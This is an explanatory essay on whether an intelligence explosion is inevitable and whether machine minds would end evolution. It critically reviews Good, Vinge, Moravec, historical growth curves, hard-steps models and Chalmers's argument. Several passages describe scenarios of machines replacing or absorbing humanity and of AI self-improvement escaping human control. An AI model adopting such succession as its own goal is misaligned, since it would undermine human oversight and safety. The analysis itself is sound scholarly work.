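# Is an intelligence explosion inevitable, and would it be the end of evolution or one phase of it?

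## What the claim says and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines became good at designing better machines. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and some people who expect such an event make it part of a much larger story. In its strongest version, matter produced life, life produced minds, and minds produced technology, each step faster than the one before. Technology will now produce minds that need no living body. Those minds will improve themselves at a speed biological evolution cannot match, they will replace or absorb the minds that made them, and nothing will come after them. On this view, which this report calls the endpoint claim, non-organic intelligence is the natural final stage of material and technological evolution, and humanity is a step on the way.

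It bundles together three questions:

- Must an intelligence explosion happen?
- Would non-organic intelligence be the last stage, or would something follow it?
- Would organic minds, ours included, be secure once it existed?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If the explosion happens, further stages could still follow. The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković has sketched one, called "post-postbiological evolution". In Moynihan's account of it in *Greening the Heavens* (2020), machinery first takes over from biology, and then the gap between natural and artificial things starts to close again as technology improves. Eventually, computing might become so efficient that it runs through a planet's grass, marine plants and coral reefs. Nobody knows how likely that is, but it only has to be coherent to show that an explosion need not be the end of evolution.

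Machines could displace people over a century without an intelligence explosion. They beat the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that a record like this implies only that machines overtake people gradually, one ability after another.

The fate of organic minds is a separate question. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal imagined a technically altered part of humanity leaving for space while everyone else stayed on earth, in a zoo so well run that they never noticed they were in one. Those people survive and may live well, but it is harder to call them secure, because everything they have depends on what the altered humans continue to want.

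### The terms

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. An intelligence explosion is one possible result. If each round yielded a smaller gain than the last, the process would continue without causing an explosion.

Good put no figure on the speed of an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts did in 2023, when it asked machine-learning researchers about a feedback loop in which AI automates most research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely. This figure measures expert opinion about likelihood, and many of those respondents presumably also thought it might not happen.

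A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to be about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called a mind like ours that merely ran faster "weakly" superhuman, and a mind that differed in kind "strongly" superhuman. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time.

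An organic mind runs on a living, biologically evolved body. Humans and other animals have organic minds, and so does a person with an electronic implant. A postbiological intelligence or civilisation no longer depends on biological bodies, though it might still keep forests, pets or people.

### What "endpoint" can mean

In one sense, an endpoint is a state that a process tends towards, as a marble released almost anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest near the bottom. To show that machine intelligence is this kind of endpoint, we would need evidence that many different starting points lead to it, which is difficult to get with only one planet to study. Such an endpoint also need not be permanent, since a hard enough knock would send the marble out of the bowl.

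An endpoint can also mean a state that a process cannot leave. Extinction is an example, since a species can go extinct by accident, with no earlier tendency in that direction, and it does not come back. Machine intelligence would be an endpoint in this sense only if it could have no successor, could not collapse and could not give way to biology again. This is much harder to prove than a tendency toward machine intelligence.

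People also use "end" to mean a purpose, the state that a process exists to bring about, as scaffolding exists for the sake of a house. A process's purpose is a poor way to predict its outcome, because the process can stop early, as when builders abandon a house half finished.

The endpoint claim gets much of its persuasiveness from shifts between these senses. Someone offers evidence of a tendency (brains got bigger, computers got faster) and concludes that it has a final stage, or speaks as though the universe had a goal. The writers who developed the claim used different senses, and several of them were more careful than the short version suggests.

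### From Butler to Vinge

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the young Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the vocabulary of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler described machines as a new kingdom, after the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms, and said they all descended from the lever. He wrote that watches had shrunk from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He called the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe a rudimentary organ, because it had once been broad and flat to keep the heat off the table. He argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals.

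Butler concluded that people were making their own successors. He wrote that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would be treated kindly because the machines would need people to build and repair them. The letter is partly a joke, and it ends with a demand to destroy every machine on earth. But it already contains the idea of succession by descent, and its tone is confident, with Butler calling the outcome "simply a question of time". He expected the change to take ages rather than happen in a runaway.

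Bernal, a crystallographer, expected humanity's successor to come from within the human species. In his scheme, people first live an ordinary bodily life of sixty to a hundred and twenty years. Surgeons then transfer the brain to a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and wire its nerves to instruments and mechanical limbs. Next they connect brains to one another, forming a compound mind that outlives its members because each passes on its memories before it dies. Synthetic parts gradually replace brain cells until none of the original living substance remains. Bernal wrote that "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end." He thought this transformation would happen because the human body must sooner or later become the limit on what people can do.

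Bernal was less sure of the rest. He gave something like his scheme "about an even chance". He thought a new form of life usually grows up beside the old one, just as more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. But he allowed that there might not be room for both, in which case the better organised beings would reduce the numbers of the others. He wrote that the last stage he could picture, in which minds dissolve into radiation, "may be an end or a beginning". His book opens with a warning that applies to this whole literature. He wrote that there is a future of desire and a future of fate, and that people have never learnt to separate the two in their reasoning.

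In *The Biosphere and the Noosphere*, the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky (1945) took up an observation that the American geologist James Dana called cephalization. Over at least two billion years, the central nervous system has grown, unevenly, from crustaceans through squid-like molluscs to humans. Vernadsky added that once a brain reaches a certain level, it never falls back. With humans, thought began to alter the planet itself, and he pointed to the metallic iron, aluminium and thousands of artificial compounds that industry was making. He called this new state of the planet the noosphere, from the Greek for mind.

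Vernadsky's description of the noosphere as "the last of many stages" sounds final, but he may have meant only "latest", because in the same passage he likened it to an earlier stage, the spread of the great forests tens of millions of years ago. Writing in 1943, he also told his readers that they could face the future with confidence because democratic ideals were in tune with the laws of nature. Nothing in the fossil record of nervous systems supports that, and it is a fair example of what Bernal had warned about.

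Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who helped to develop the idea of the noosphere, believed that evolution has a purpose. In his scheme, often called universal evolution, the universe progresses from inanimate matter to life and then to thought, with complexity and consciousness rising together, and finally to a convergence of humanity that he called the Omega Point. In *The Christian Phenomenon*, the epilogue to his best-known book, Teilhard de Chardin (1955) presents Christ as the centre and end of history, in whom the universe reaches completion. This endpoint is also the purpose of everything that came before it. Neither Teilhard nor Vernadsky expected non-organic minds to succeed humanity; the endpoint claim keeps their sequence of stages but makes such minds the final one.

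Biologists reject purpose in evolution because natural selection cannot work toward a goal. Individuals vary, and the traits of those that leave more offspring where they live become more common. Each step depends on conditions at the time, so a trait's usefulness in a million years does not help it spread today. Fitness is also relative to an environment, so there is no single scale on which humans rank above bacteria.

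This objection refutes the idea of an endpoint as a purpose, but not the other two senses of the word. Evolution may still show a tendency if similar pressures keep recurring, even with nothing aiming at it. Technology differs because engineers do have goals, but those goals belong to the engineers, who disagree and change their minds.

I. J. Good gave the claim a driving force that, unlike Teilhard's, did not rely on purpose. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work would design better machines still. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. Good also called this machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The phrase is about the end of human inventing, and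 the machines would presumably go on, though people often take it to be about the end of history. He added the condition, which Vinge quotes and many others omit, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The roboticist Hans Moravec brought the word "postbiological" to a wide public. His book *Mind Children* (1988) starts from the fact that humans have two inheritances, their genes and a growing body of culture stored in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still depends on human bodies. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job". In his account, this happens because machines are better carriers of information, and it requires no hostility.

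Moravec wrote of humanity being replaced, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Leithauser's review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, described a slightly different outcome, a new fork in the tree of life with an empire of organic life on one side and an empire of inorganic life on the other. A fork does not by itself remove the older branch, so replacement needs a separate argument. Moravec also accepted the biologists' point, writing that evolution is "blind to the future" and that people, who can see a little way ahead, are free to choose goals and steer.

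In 1993 Vinge gave the forecast a date, predicting that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the wider range runs to 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a term the mathematician John von Neumann had used for accelerating progress in general. Vinge argued that the speed would come from the same source as humanity's lead over other animals. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and faster minds would bring a similar speedup over human thought.

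He believed that competition made the outcome inevitable if it was possible at all. He listed four routes to it: computers, networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The last would produce superhuman minds that were still organic, so an intelligence explosion need not mean that non-organic minds take over. He also described how the explosion might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress in hardware would then level off because nobody could automate the design work. People would enjoy a golden age, but progress would end there, with organic minds as the last stage.

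### Why the question is pressing now

Good and Vinge wrote about a hypothetical machine that could do AI research, and AI companies have since set out to build one. Early in 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning towards superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested that AI systems helping to make smarter AI systems could give the United States a lasting lead over China, and DeepMind was hiring engineers to work on automating AI research. Hastings-Woodhouse, who gathered these statements in March 2025, cautions that companies gain from hype, and she insists that people can still choose not to build such a machine. In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had already published a comparison of leading models with more than fifty human experts on AI research tasks. The models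 did better than the experts with a two-hour time limit and worse with an eight-hour limit. By late 2026 those models are several generations old.

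## Does the long record of evolution point towards machine intelligence?

The main evidence that evolution tends towards machine intelligence is that major changes have come faster and faster. Cells with a nucleus appeared about two billion years after life began. Farming came roughly two million years after the first stone tools, writing about six thousand years after farming, and the transistor little more than a century after the telegraph. If the gaps keep shrinking, the next major change should come soon, and a machine that can think is the obvious candidate.

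This argument depends on all those events belonging to one series, which makes sense only if some single quantity increases across stars, cells, brains and cities. It also depends on the series continuing as it has so far.

### A single scale for stars and societies

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has proposed such a quantity. His energy rate density, written Φm, is the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. He measures it in ergs per second per gram, and ten thousand of those units make one watt per kilogram. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is about 2. The figure is 0.5 for the Milky Way, 75 for the Earth's geosphere, about 900 for plants, about 40,000 for animals and about 500,000 for human society. The values rise in the order in which these things appeared, which makes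 the scheme attractive. *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* points out a surprising result, that a gram of human brain handles far more energy each second than a gram of an active star.

Chaisson's reason for dividing by mass weakens the result, though. He rejects total energy flow as a measure of complexity because stars and galaxies handle vastly more energy than living things, and he takes life to be more complex than any star. That intuition is sensible, but he used it to choose the measure, so he cannot count life's ranking above stars as a discovery.

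The details of the measure are also a problem. Birds score higher than people, as the blog web3.lu notes, so a high score alone doesn't show where evolution is heading. The figure for society is roughly the world's energy use, some 18 trillion watts, divided by the body weight of seven billion people. Including the weight of their buildings and machines would lower it a great deal. The measure also doesn't reflect what a system does with its energy. If engineers redesigned a processor to do the same calculations on half the power, its score would fall.

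Chaisson (2013) put society and its devices at a million or more on the scale and identified some general trends, but did not use it to forecast machine intelligence. He declined to predict the future because evolution is "a decidedly unpredictable subject".

### Curves that run to a date

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, was much less cautious. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored. In the first four, it is stored successively in the structure of atoms, DNA, nervous systems, and the designs of technology. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, the resulting intelligence spreads out from Earth and uses the matter and energy of the universe for its own purposes. The first four epochs describe the past and the last two are forecasts, but numbering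 them in a single list makes the forecasts look better supported than they are. Kurzweil's scheme also differs from the endpoint claim because people merge with technology in the fifth epoch and so continue into the later stages in some form.

Kurzweil backed the scheme with a chart of milestones separated by shorter and shorter intervals. One version used Theodore Modis's list of 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution. Korotayev (2018) fitted the same kind of curve to both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*.

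His method is simple. For each event, he took the number of years until the next one and divided one by it. If the next event came 200 years later, the rate of change was 1/200 of an event per year. He then fitted the formula

y = C/(t* − t)

where y is the rate at time t, C is a constant and t* is the date at which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the rate becomes infinite. A curve of this kind is a hyperbola. Kurzweil had called his own pattern exponential, but an exponential quantity doubles in a fixed time and never becomes infinite. On a hyperbola, the rate doubles whenever the time left before t* halves, so the doublings themselves come faster and faster.

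The best fit was C = 2.05 and t* = 2029 for Modis's list, and C = 1.9 and t* = 2027 for Panov's. With C at about 2, the curve gives these approximate rates of major events: two billion years ago, one per billion years; around AD 29, one per thousand years; and around 1829, one per century.

Korotayev seriously doubted such lists until he saw how closely Modis's and Panov's results agreed, even though the two had shared no sources. He was also struck that the results matched a famous 1960 paper, in which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

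A short calculation shows what such a curve demands. Panov found that each phase in his list was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Suppose, in round figures, that each interval is 2.7 times shorter than the last and that the latest lasted 37 years. The next then lasts about 14 years, the one after that about 5, and the following one not quite 2. All the further intervals together come to

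37/2.7 + 37/2.7² + 37/2.7³ + … = 37/(2.7 − 1) = 37/1.7 ≈ 22 years.

So infinitely many revolutions, each comparable to farming or the steam engine, would have to fit into 22 years. The tenth would last about sixteen hours and the twentieth less than three seconds. But people need time to build factories, and signals need time to cross a circuit, so the interval between revolutions has a minimum length. The actual pace of change must therefore depart from the curve before the date arrives, and what happens instead is an open question.

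Korotayev thinks that growth slows down, as world population growth already has. Population followed the hyperbola closely until the early 1970s and has fallen further and further below it since. In October 2026, about five weeks before von Foerster's date, it stands at a little over eight billion. The path now looks more like a logistic curve, a stretched S in which growth speeds up until a turning point in the middle, then slows towards a ceiling. Korotayev reads t* as a rough marker of that turning point and argues that the slowdown began a few decades before it. Modis reads his own list the same way, with the fastest change around 2000. Panov's calculation put the date at 2004, and he went on to study the slowing of scientific and technological growth.

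Economic output shows a similar bend. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, lists how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since AD 1. The first took a thousand years, and the one that ended in 1975 took fifteen. The next took twenty, and the one after that took longer still.

Others expect the slowdown to be temporary, or the turning point to be more dramatic. An essay from Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether this one will differ. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, expects a crucial branching of possible futures around the middle of this century. He bases this on extrapolations by several researchers, including Panov, but Korotayev objects that Panov's result was 2004, not mid-century.

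The population curve at least has a plausible mechanism behind it. More people meant more inventors, whose inventions fed more people. That loop weakened when greater wealth stopped leading to larger families. Machines that do research might restore it, so the equations of AI self-improvement, covered in the next section, matter more to the forecast than the age of the Milky Way.

### How the choice of events shapes the curve

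The event lists have a more basic problem, which arithmetic alone can show. Suppose each date on a list is half as long ago as the one before: 1,000 years ago, 500, 250, 125 and so on. The gap after the first date is 500 years, so the rate is 1/500, or 2/1,000. The gap after the second is 250 years, so the rate is 1/250, or 2/500. At every date, the rate equals 2 divided by the number of years before the present. This is Korotayev's hyperbola, with C equal to 2 and t* equal to the day someone wrote the list.

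Anyone who remembers the recent past in more detail than the distant past tends to produce a list like this. Modis and Panov made theirs between about 2000 and 2005, and the fitted dates fall within three decades of that. A scholar making such a list in 1900 would probably have found a singularity early in the twentieth century, with the telephone and the motor car among the final milestones.

The two lists come from different sources but share a bias, because both men looked back from the same moment and were interested in their own ancestors. Every entry on either list from about the last 30 million years concerns apes or humans. Grasses spread across whole continents over the same period, and a list of turning points in their history would look quite different.

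Modis and Panov also had a lot of freedom to decide what counted as one event. A single milestone on Modis's list covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Splitting it up would have made the rate at that point several times higher. Modis puts the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs at 54.6 million years ago and Panov at 66 million, yet both lists give an almost perfect fit because an error of that size hardly shows on a logarithmic scale covering billions of years. The fit is also less impressive than it looks because the time left until t* consists mostly of the gaps still to come, so the two quantities on the graph are partly calculated from the same numbers.

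Still, population and output did grow faster and faster until the twentieth century, and a count of people does not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. The figures for early periods are very poor, however. One participant in an online discussion titled *Does economic history point toward a singularity* adds that if we specify a curve plus error without saying how the errors behave, any curve fits the data, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline.

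### Growth in separate phases

The economist Robin Hanson draws a different shape through much the same past. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output going back two million years. He treated them as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a steady rate until a faster way of growing takes over. His preferred version gives these figures, with the growth of animal brains added for comparison:

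| What grew | Time to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The date for industry looks late because the model has industry overtaking farming slowly, as the two help each other grow, whereas farming competed with hunting for land and labour and displaced it abruptly. This version differs from the data by 1.7% on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola differs by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why growth stays steady for so long and then jumps.

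Hanson then asked whether growth could speed up again. If the next jump resembles the earlier ones, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the change could come within a century. By December 2000, Hanson (2000) was writing of a doubling time measured in days, and a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, gives a month or less.

If AI brought about such a change, it would be an intelligence explosion or something very like one, but it would be a phase with its own steady rate of growth, however fast. The pattern that leads us to expect a fourth economic mode also gives some reason to expect a fifth, and no reason to think either would be the last. Hanson's model therefore slightly supports an intelligence explosion, but gives hardly any support to the idea that it would be the end of evolution.

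Choice affects this model too, through the number of modes rather than a list of events. Hanson also tried a simpler formula that adds the modes together. It needed an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. With that formula the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years, so the narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks depends heavily on his preferred version. That range comes from only three earlier jumps, one of which, from brain growth to hunting, compares the size of an organ with the size of an economy. For the time before 10,000 BC, the model relies on only two population estimates. Hanson writes in his abstract that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

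### A drive towards complexity, or room to spread

The economic record begins after a species capable of having an economy had evolved. The case for a natural path from matter to machines also requires biological evolution to favour intelligence, and palaeontologists disagree about whether it does.

Stephen Jay Gould thought that rising complexity needed no special explanation. In *Full House* (1996) he compared it to a drunkard staggering beside a wall, which represents the least complexity a living thing can have. Life began close to that minimum. Lineages could then become more or less complex, but none could go below the minimum, so life only had room to spread towards greater complexity.

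In a simple model, a coin toss at each step moves a lineage one unit away from the wall of minimum complexity for heads and one unit towards it for tails, and the wall turns it back. After n steps, its average distance from the wall is about 0.8 × √n. That is 8 units after a hundred steps and 80 after ten thousand, so going ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. The complexity of the most complex creatures rises over time, even though no toss favours complexity. The space beside the wall remains the most crowded, and the bacteria still there vastly outnumber everything else.

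This explains much of what impressed Vernadsky, who noted that the largest brains had grown over geological time. A record of the largest brains follows only the lineages that drifted furthest towards large size. The steady doubling of brain size in Hanson's table can also fit Gould's account. A single random walk would set new records more and more slowly, but lineages branch. If their number keeps multiplying, the largest brain size can keep doubling at a steady rate even when brains in each lineage are as likely to shrink as to grow.

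A better test is to look at lineages that start well above the minimum complexity for life. If evolution drives organisms towards complexity, most of those lineages should keep getting more complex. Many have become simpler instead, including tapeworms, which live in other animals' guts and have lost their digestive tract.

Gould also believed that history depends on accidents. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined rewinding the history of life to an early point and letting it run again, and he doubted that anything like humans would appear a second time. Simon Conway Morris, who studied the same Cambrian fossils that Gould wrote about, reached the opposite conclusion. He argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that only a limited number of designs work, so separate lineages keep arriving at the same ones, including intelligence. Biologists call this pattern convergence.

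Many complex traits have evolved more than once. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that image-forming eyes evolved about forty separate times. Crows use tools, and wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes follow another animal's gaze. Octopuses solve problems and use tools, although the last ancestor they shared with us was probably a tiny marine worm.

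These examples of convergence show that parts of intelligence evolve easily in animals, which already have nerve cells to build with, so clever animals look likely. The examples are weaker evidence of how often animals evolve in the first place, and they don't show that the parts usually come together in a species that builds machines. As far as anyone knows, that has happened once in about four billion years, so there is no second case for studying the step from clever animals to thinking machines.

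### Hard steps

Evolution's single success in producing human intelligence is hard to interpret as evidence because we could not have observed a failure. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to learn something from its timing. The Earth was about five billion years old when people appeared, and the Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years in all. Carter could see no connection between the pace of evolution and a star's fuel supply, so he found it odd that the two figures were so close.

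Carter considered how long intelligent life usually takes to evolve. If it needs far less than ten billion years, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it needs about as long as it took here, the match is just a coincidence. If it needs far longer, it never evolves on most planets, and where it does, it usually appears late in the time available. Carter chose the last explanation and proposed that the path to intelligence includes "hard steps", each of which is unlikely to happen in the time available.

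In this model, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On planets that succeed within a time limit T, the last step therefore comes on average at n/(n + 1) of T, which is halfway for one step, two-thirds for two and five-sixths for five. Carter first estimated that there were one or two hard steps. According to later climate models, the Earth will probably become uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, long before the Sun runs out of fuel. If we have used 4.6 of an available 5.6 billion years, we are 82% of the way through, which fits between four and five steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) raised his estimate accordingly.

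The steps should also come at roughly even intervals, however much they differ in difficulty. Someone with one hour to open two locks by guesswork, where one usually takes ten hours and the other a hundred, will almost always fail. But when they succeed, each lock takes about twenty minutes on average, with twenty minutes to spare, because only a quick success on the harder lock leaves time for the other. The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and that the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

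If Carter was right, the history of life on Earth does not show a tendency towards intelligence. Observers on one of the few planets where intelligence evolved would look back on a steady climb towards it, however unlikely it had been. This is a serious problem for the claim that matter leads naturally to mind, on which every later step in the sequence depends.

Mills and colleagues do not accept that the steps were hard. The main evidence that the steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. Other lineages may have taken the same steps and then died out without trace. Plants and algae descend from an ancient cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium, which biologists long regarded as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing only 90 to 140 million years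 ago. Only three photosynthetic species from this lineage are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out. Alternatively, the first success may have prevented a second, either by filling the available niches or by changing the planet, as when oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

Mills and colleagues instead attribute the late arrival of humans to oxygen levels. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, judging by the highest settlements on Earth, and an open fire needs about 88%. Oxygen did not settle near its modern level until about 400 million years ago, so the atmosphere has suited humans for only about the last 9% of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed much less. On this account,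 evolution took so long because the planet had to change first, mostly through the activity of living things, and not because it depended on luck.

This is a good answer to Carter's remark that he could think of no reason for a delay. It does not fully explain the coincidence he noticed, because we can still ask why oxygen rose to the necessary level so late in the Earth's habitable life, rather than billions of years earlier or never. Mills and colleagues suggest that once the right kind of photosynthesis existed, the rise of oxygen was only a matter of time, and that it might happen faster on other planets. They accept that if the rise was a fluke, there would still be hard steps, but geological ones. Hanson, who has worked on the hard-steps model since the 1990s, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that a sequence of roughly three to nine hard steps still explains four of the facts he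 lists reasonably well.

Telescopes may help to decide between the two accounts. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, astronomers should find few Earth-like planets with oxygen-rich air. If there are no hard steps, such planets should be common once they are old enough, and so should signs of technology. Nobody has found signs of technology so far, but the searches have covered very little of the sky. The reassessment appeared in *Science Advances* in February 2025, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets* quotes Mills saying only that the steps "may" not have been hard. That caution is fair, because the evidence comes from one planet and fits both accounts.

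Even if Mills and colleagues are entirely right, that would not be enough to establish the endpoint claim. They argue that something like humans may be a probable outcome, but they deny that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable and do not argue that machines come next. In the history they describe, new forms of life also mostly joined older ones rather than replacing them. Microbes that need no oxygen still live in seafloor mud, and we depend on much older kinds of organism for our food and the oxygen we breathe.

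### A planet that becomes one organism

Evolution might also lead to something other than machine intelligence. In *Gaia as Solaris*, Janković, Katić and Ćirković (2022) ask whether life on other planets could usually evolve towards a single living thing that covers the whole world. They take the idea from Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), in which an ocean covers almost an entire planet, seems to be alive and perhaps intelligent, and keeps the planet in a stable orbit around two suns. It has no cities, tools or computers. Their scientific starting point is the Gaia hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis, which holds that the Earth's living things together help to keep the planet habitable, and a Solaris would be the strongest possible version of that.

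The route Janković and colleagues propose begins when microbes that live together become dependent on one another. A species can lose genes for a task that its neighbours already perform, and after that it cannot live without them. Biologists call this the Black Queen hypothesis. On Earth, cells that once lived separately became permanent parts of larger cells. The researchers see no general reason why such mergers must stop before they include the whole biosphere. They suggest it would help if complex cells formed early. These took more than a billion and a half years to form on Earth, but might form sooner elsewhere. It would also help if life began in many small ponds connected by tides, where organisms could become dependent on one another more widely than in isolated pools.

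Richard Dawkins made the best-known objections to strong versions of Gaia, and they apply fully here. Natural selection needs a population of competitors, and a planet has only one biosphere. Within it, any lineage that benefits from cooperation without contributing to it should spread and break up the system. Janković and colleagues reply, following the biologist W. Ford Doolittle, that selection can work through survival without reproduction. Biospheres that regulate themselves last while others die out, so after enough time most of the survivors are stable. They add that cheating may be possible only for a limited period, since bacteria that became parts of complex cells have not gone back to living on their own.

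The reply about survival is more convincing for stability than for intelligence. Differences in how long planets stay alive might favour a biosphere that keeps its temperature steady, but it is much harder to see how they could produce something as intricate as a mind without many generations of variation and inheritance. Nobody has observed a Solaris, and the paper gives no estimate of how likely one is, so it is so far a possibility rather than a rival theory supported by evidence.

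Still, it shows how heavily the usual sequence relies on a single example. Cells, animals, tools and computers came in that order on Earth, but a planet where living things merged early might never have separate animals to make the tools. Janković and colleagues see no basis for assuming that a Solaris would be the end of its own evolution. A biosphere that had survived so long would probably be unusually good at evolving, and they think it might go on to change in ways that nobody can yet describe.

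## Does self-improvement have to become an explosion?

The historical curves leave the forecast depending on whether machines that do research can restore the loop between invention and growth. I. J. Good thought such a loop was bound to run away. Set out in full, his argument of 1965 has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
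2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step is reasonable. People designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can probably improve on itself. But the fourth step does not follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 for design ability and builds a successor that scores 110. That one builds a successor that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but none reaches 120.

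Good also compared his machine with individual people. Thousands of researchers design today's AI systems together, and a machine that outdid each of them might still add only a little to what they achieve as a group.

Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have questioned Good's use of "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are among the latest to do so. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they point out that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input slows the self-improvement loop.

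The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument with explicit assumptions in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His premises are that there will be AI (a machine at least as intelligent as a person), that AI will lead to AI+ (one more intelligent than any person), and that AI+ will lead to AI++ (one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). The last step relies on his proportionality thesis, which holds that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If each machine can build one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the machines will be more than ten times as intelligent as the first after 25 generations. The thesis is false in the series that never reaches 120.

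Each of Chalmers's premises also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. He named disasters, disinclination (those who could build the next machine decide not to) and active prevention (somebody stops them). He separately discussed obstacles that would prevent systems from having that ability at all, such as a ceiling on intelligence not far above human level, or returns that diminish too quickly.

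Chalmers claims less than Good, which makes his argument much stronger. He gives reasons to expect an explosion if the proportionality thesis is true and nothing intervenes, so his argument cannot show that an explosion must happen.

### How the growth equation behaves

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let A be AI capability and t the time in years:

dA/dt = kA^m

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and m measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. Doubling capability multiplies the speed by about 1.4 when m is 0.5, by 2 when m is 1, and by about 2.8 when m is 1.5.

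If A starts at 1, the solution is A = e^(kt) when m is 1, and otherwise

A = [1 + (1 − m)kt]^(1/(1 − m))

With k equal to 1 a year, this gives:

| Years from the start | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no value |

When m is below 1, capability keeps rising but its percentage growth slows. When m is 1, growth is exponential. When m is above 1, capability becomes infinite after 1/((m − 1)k) years. The three curves are still fairly close after the first year, and measurements of AI capability are rough, so we may not be able to tell from early data which curve we are on.

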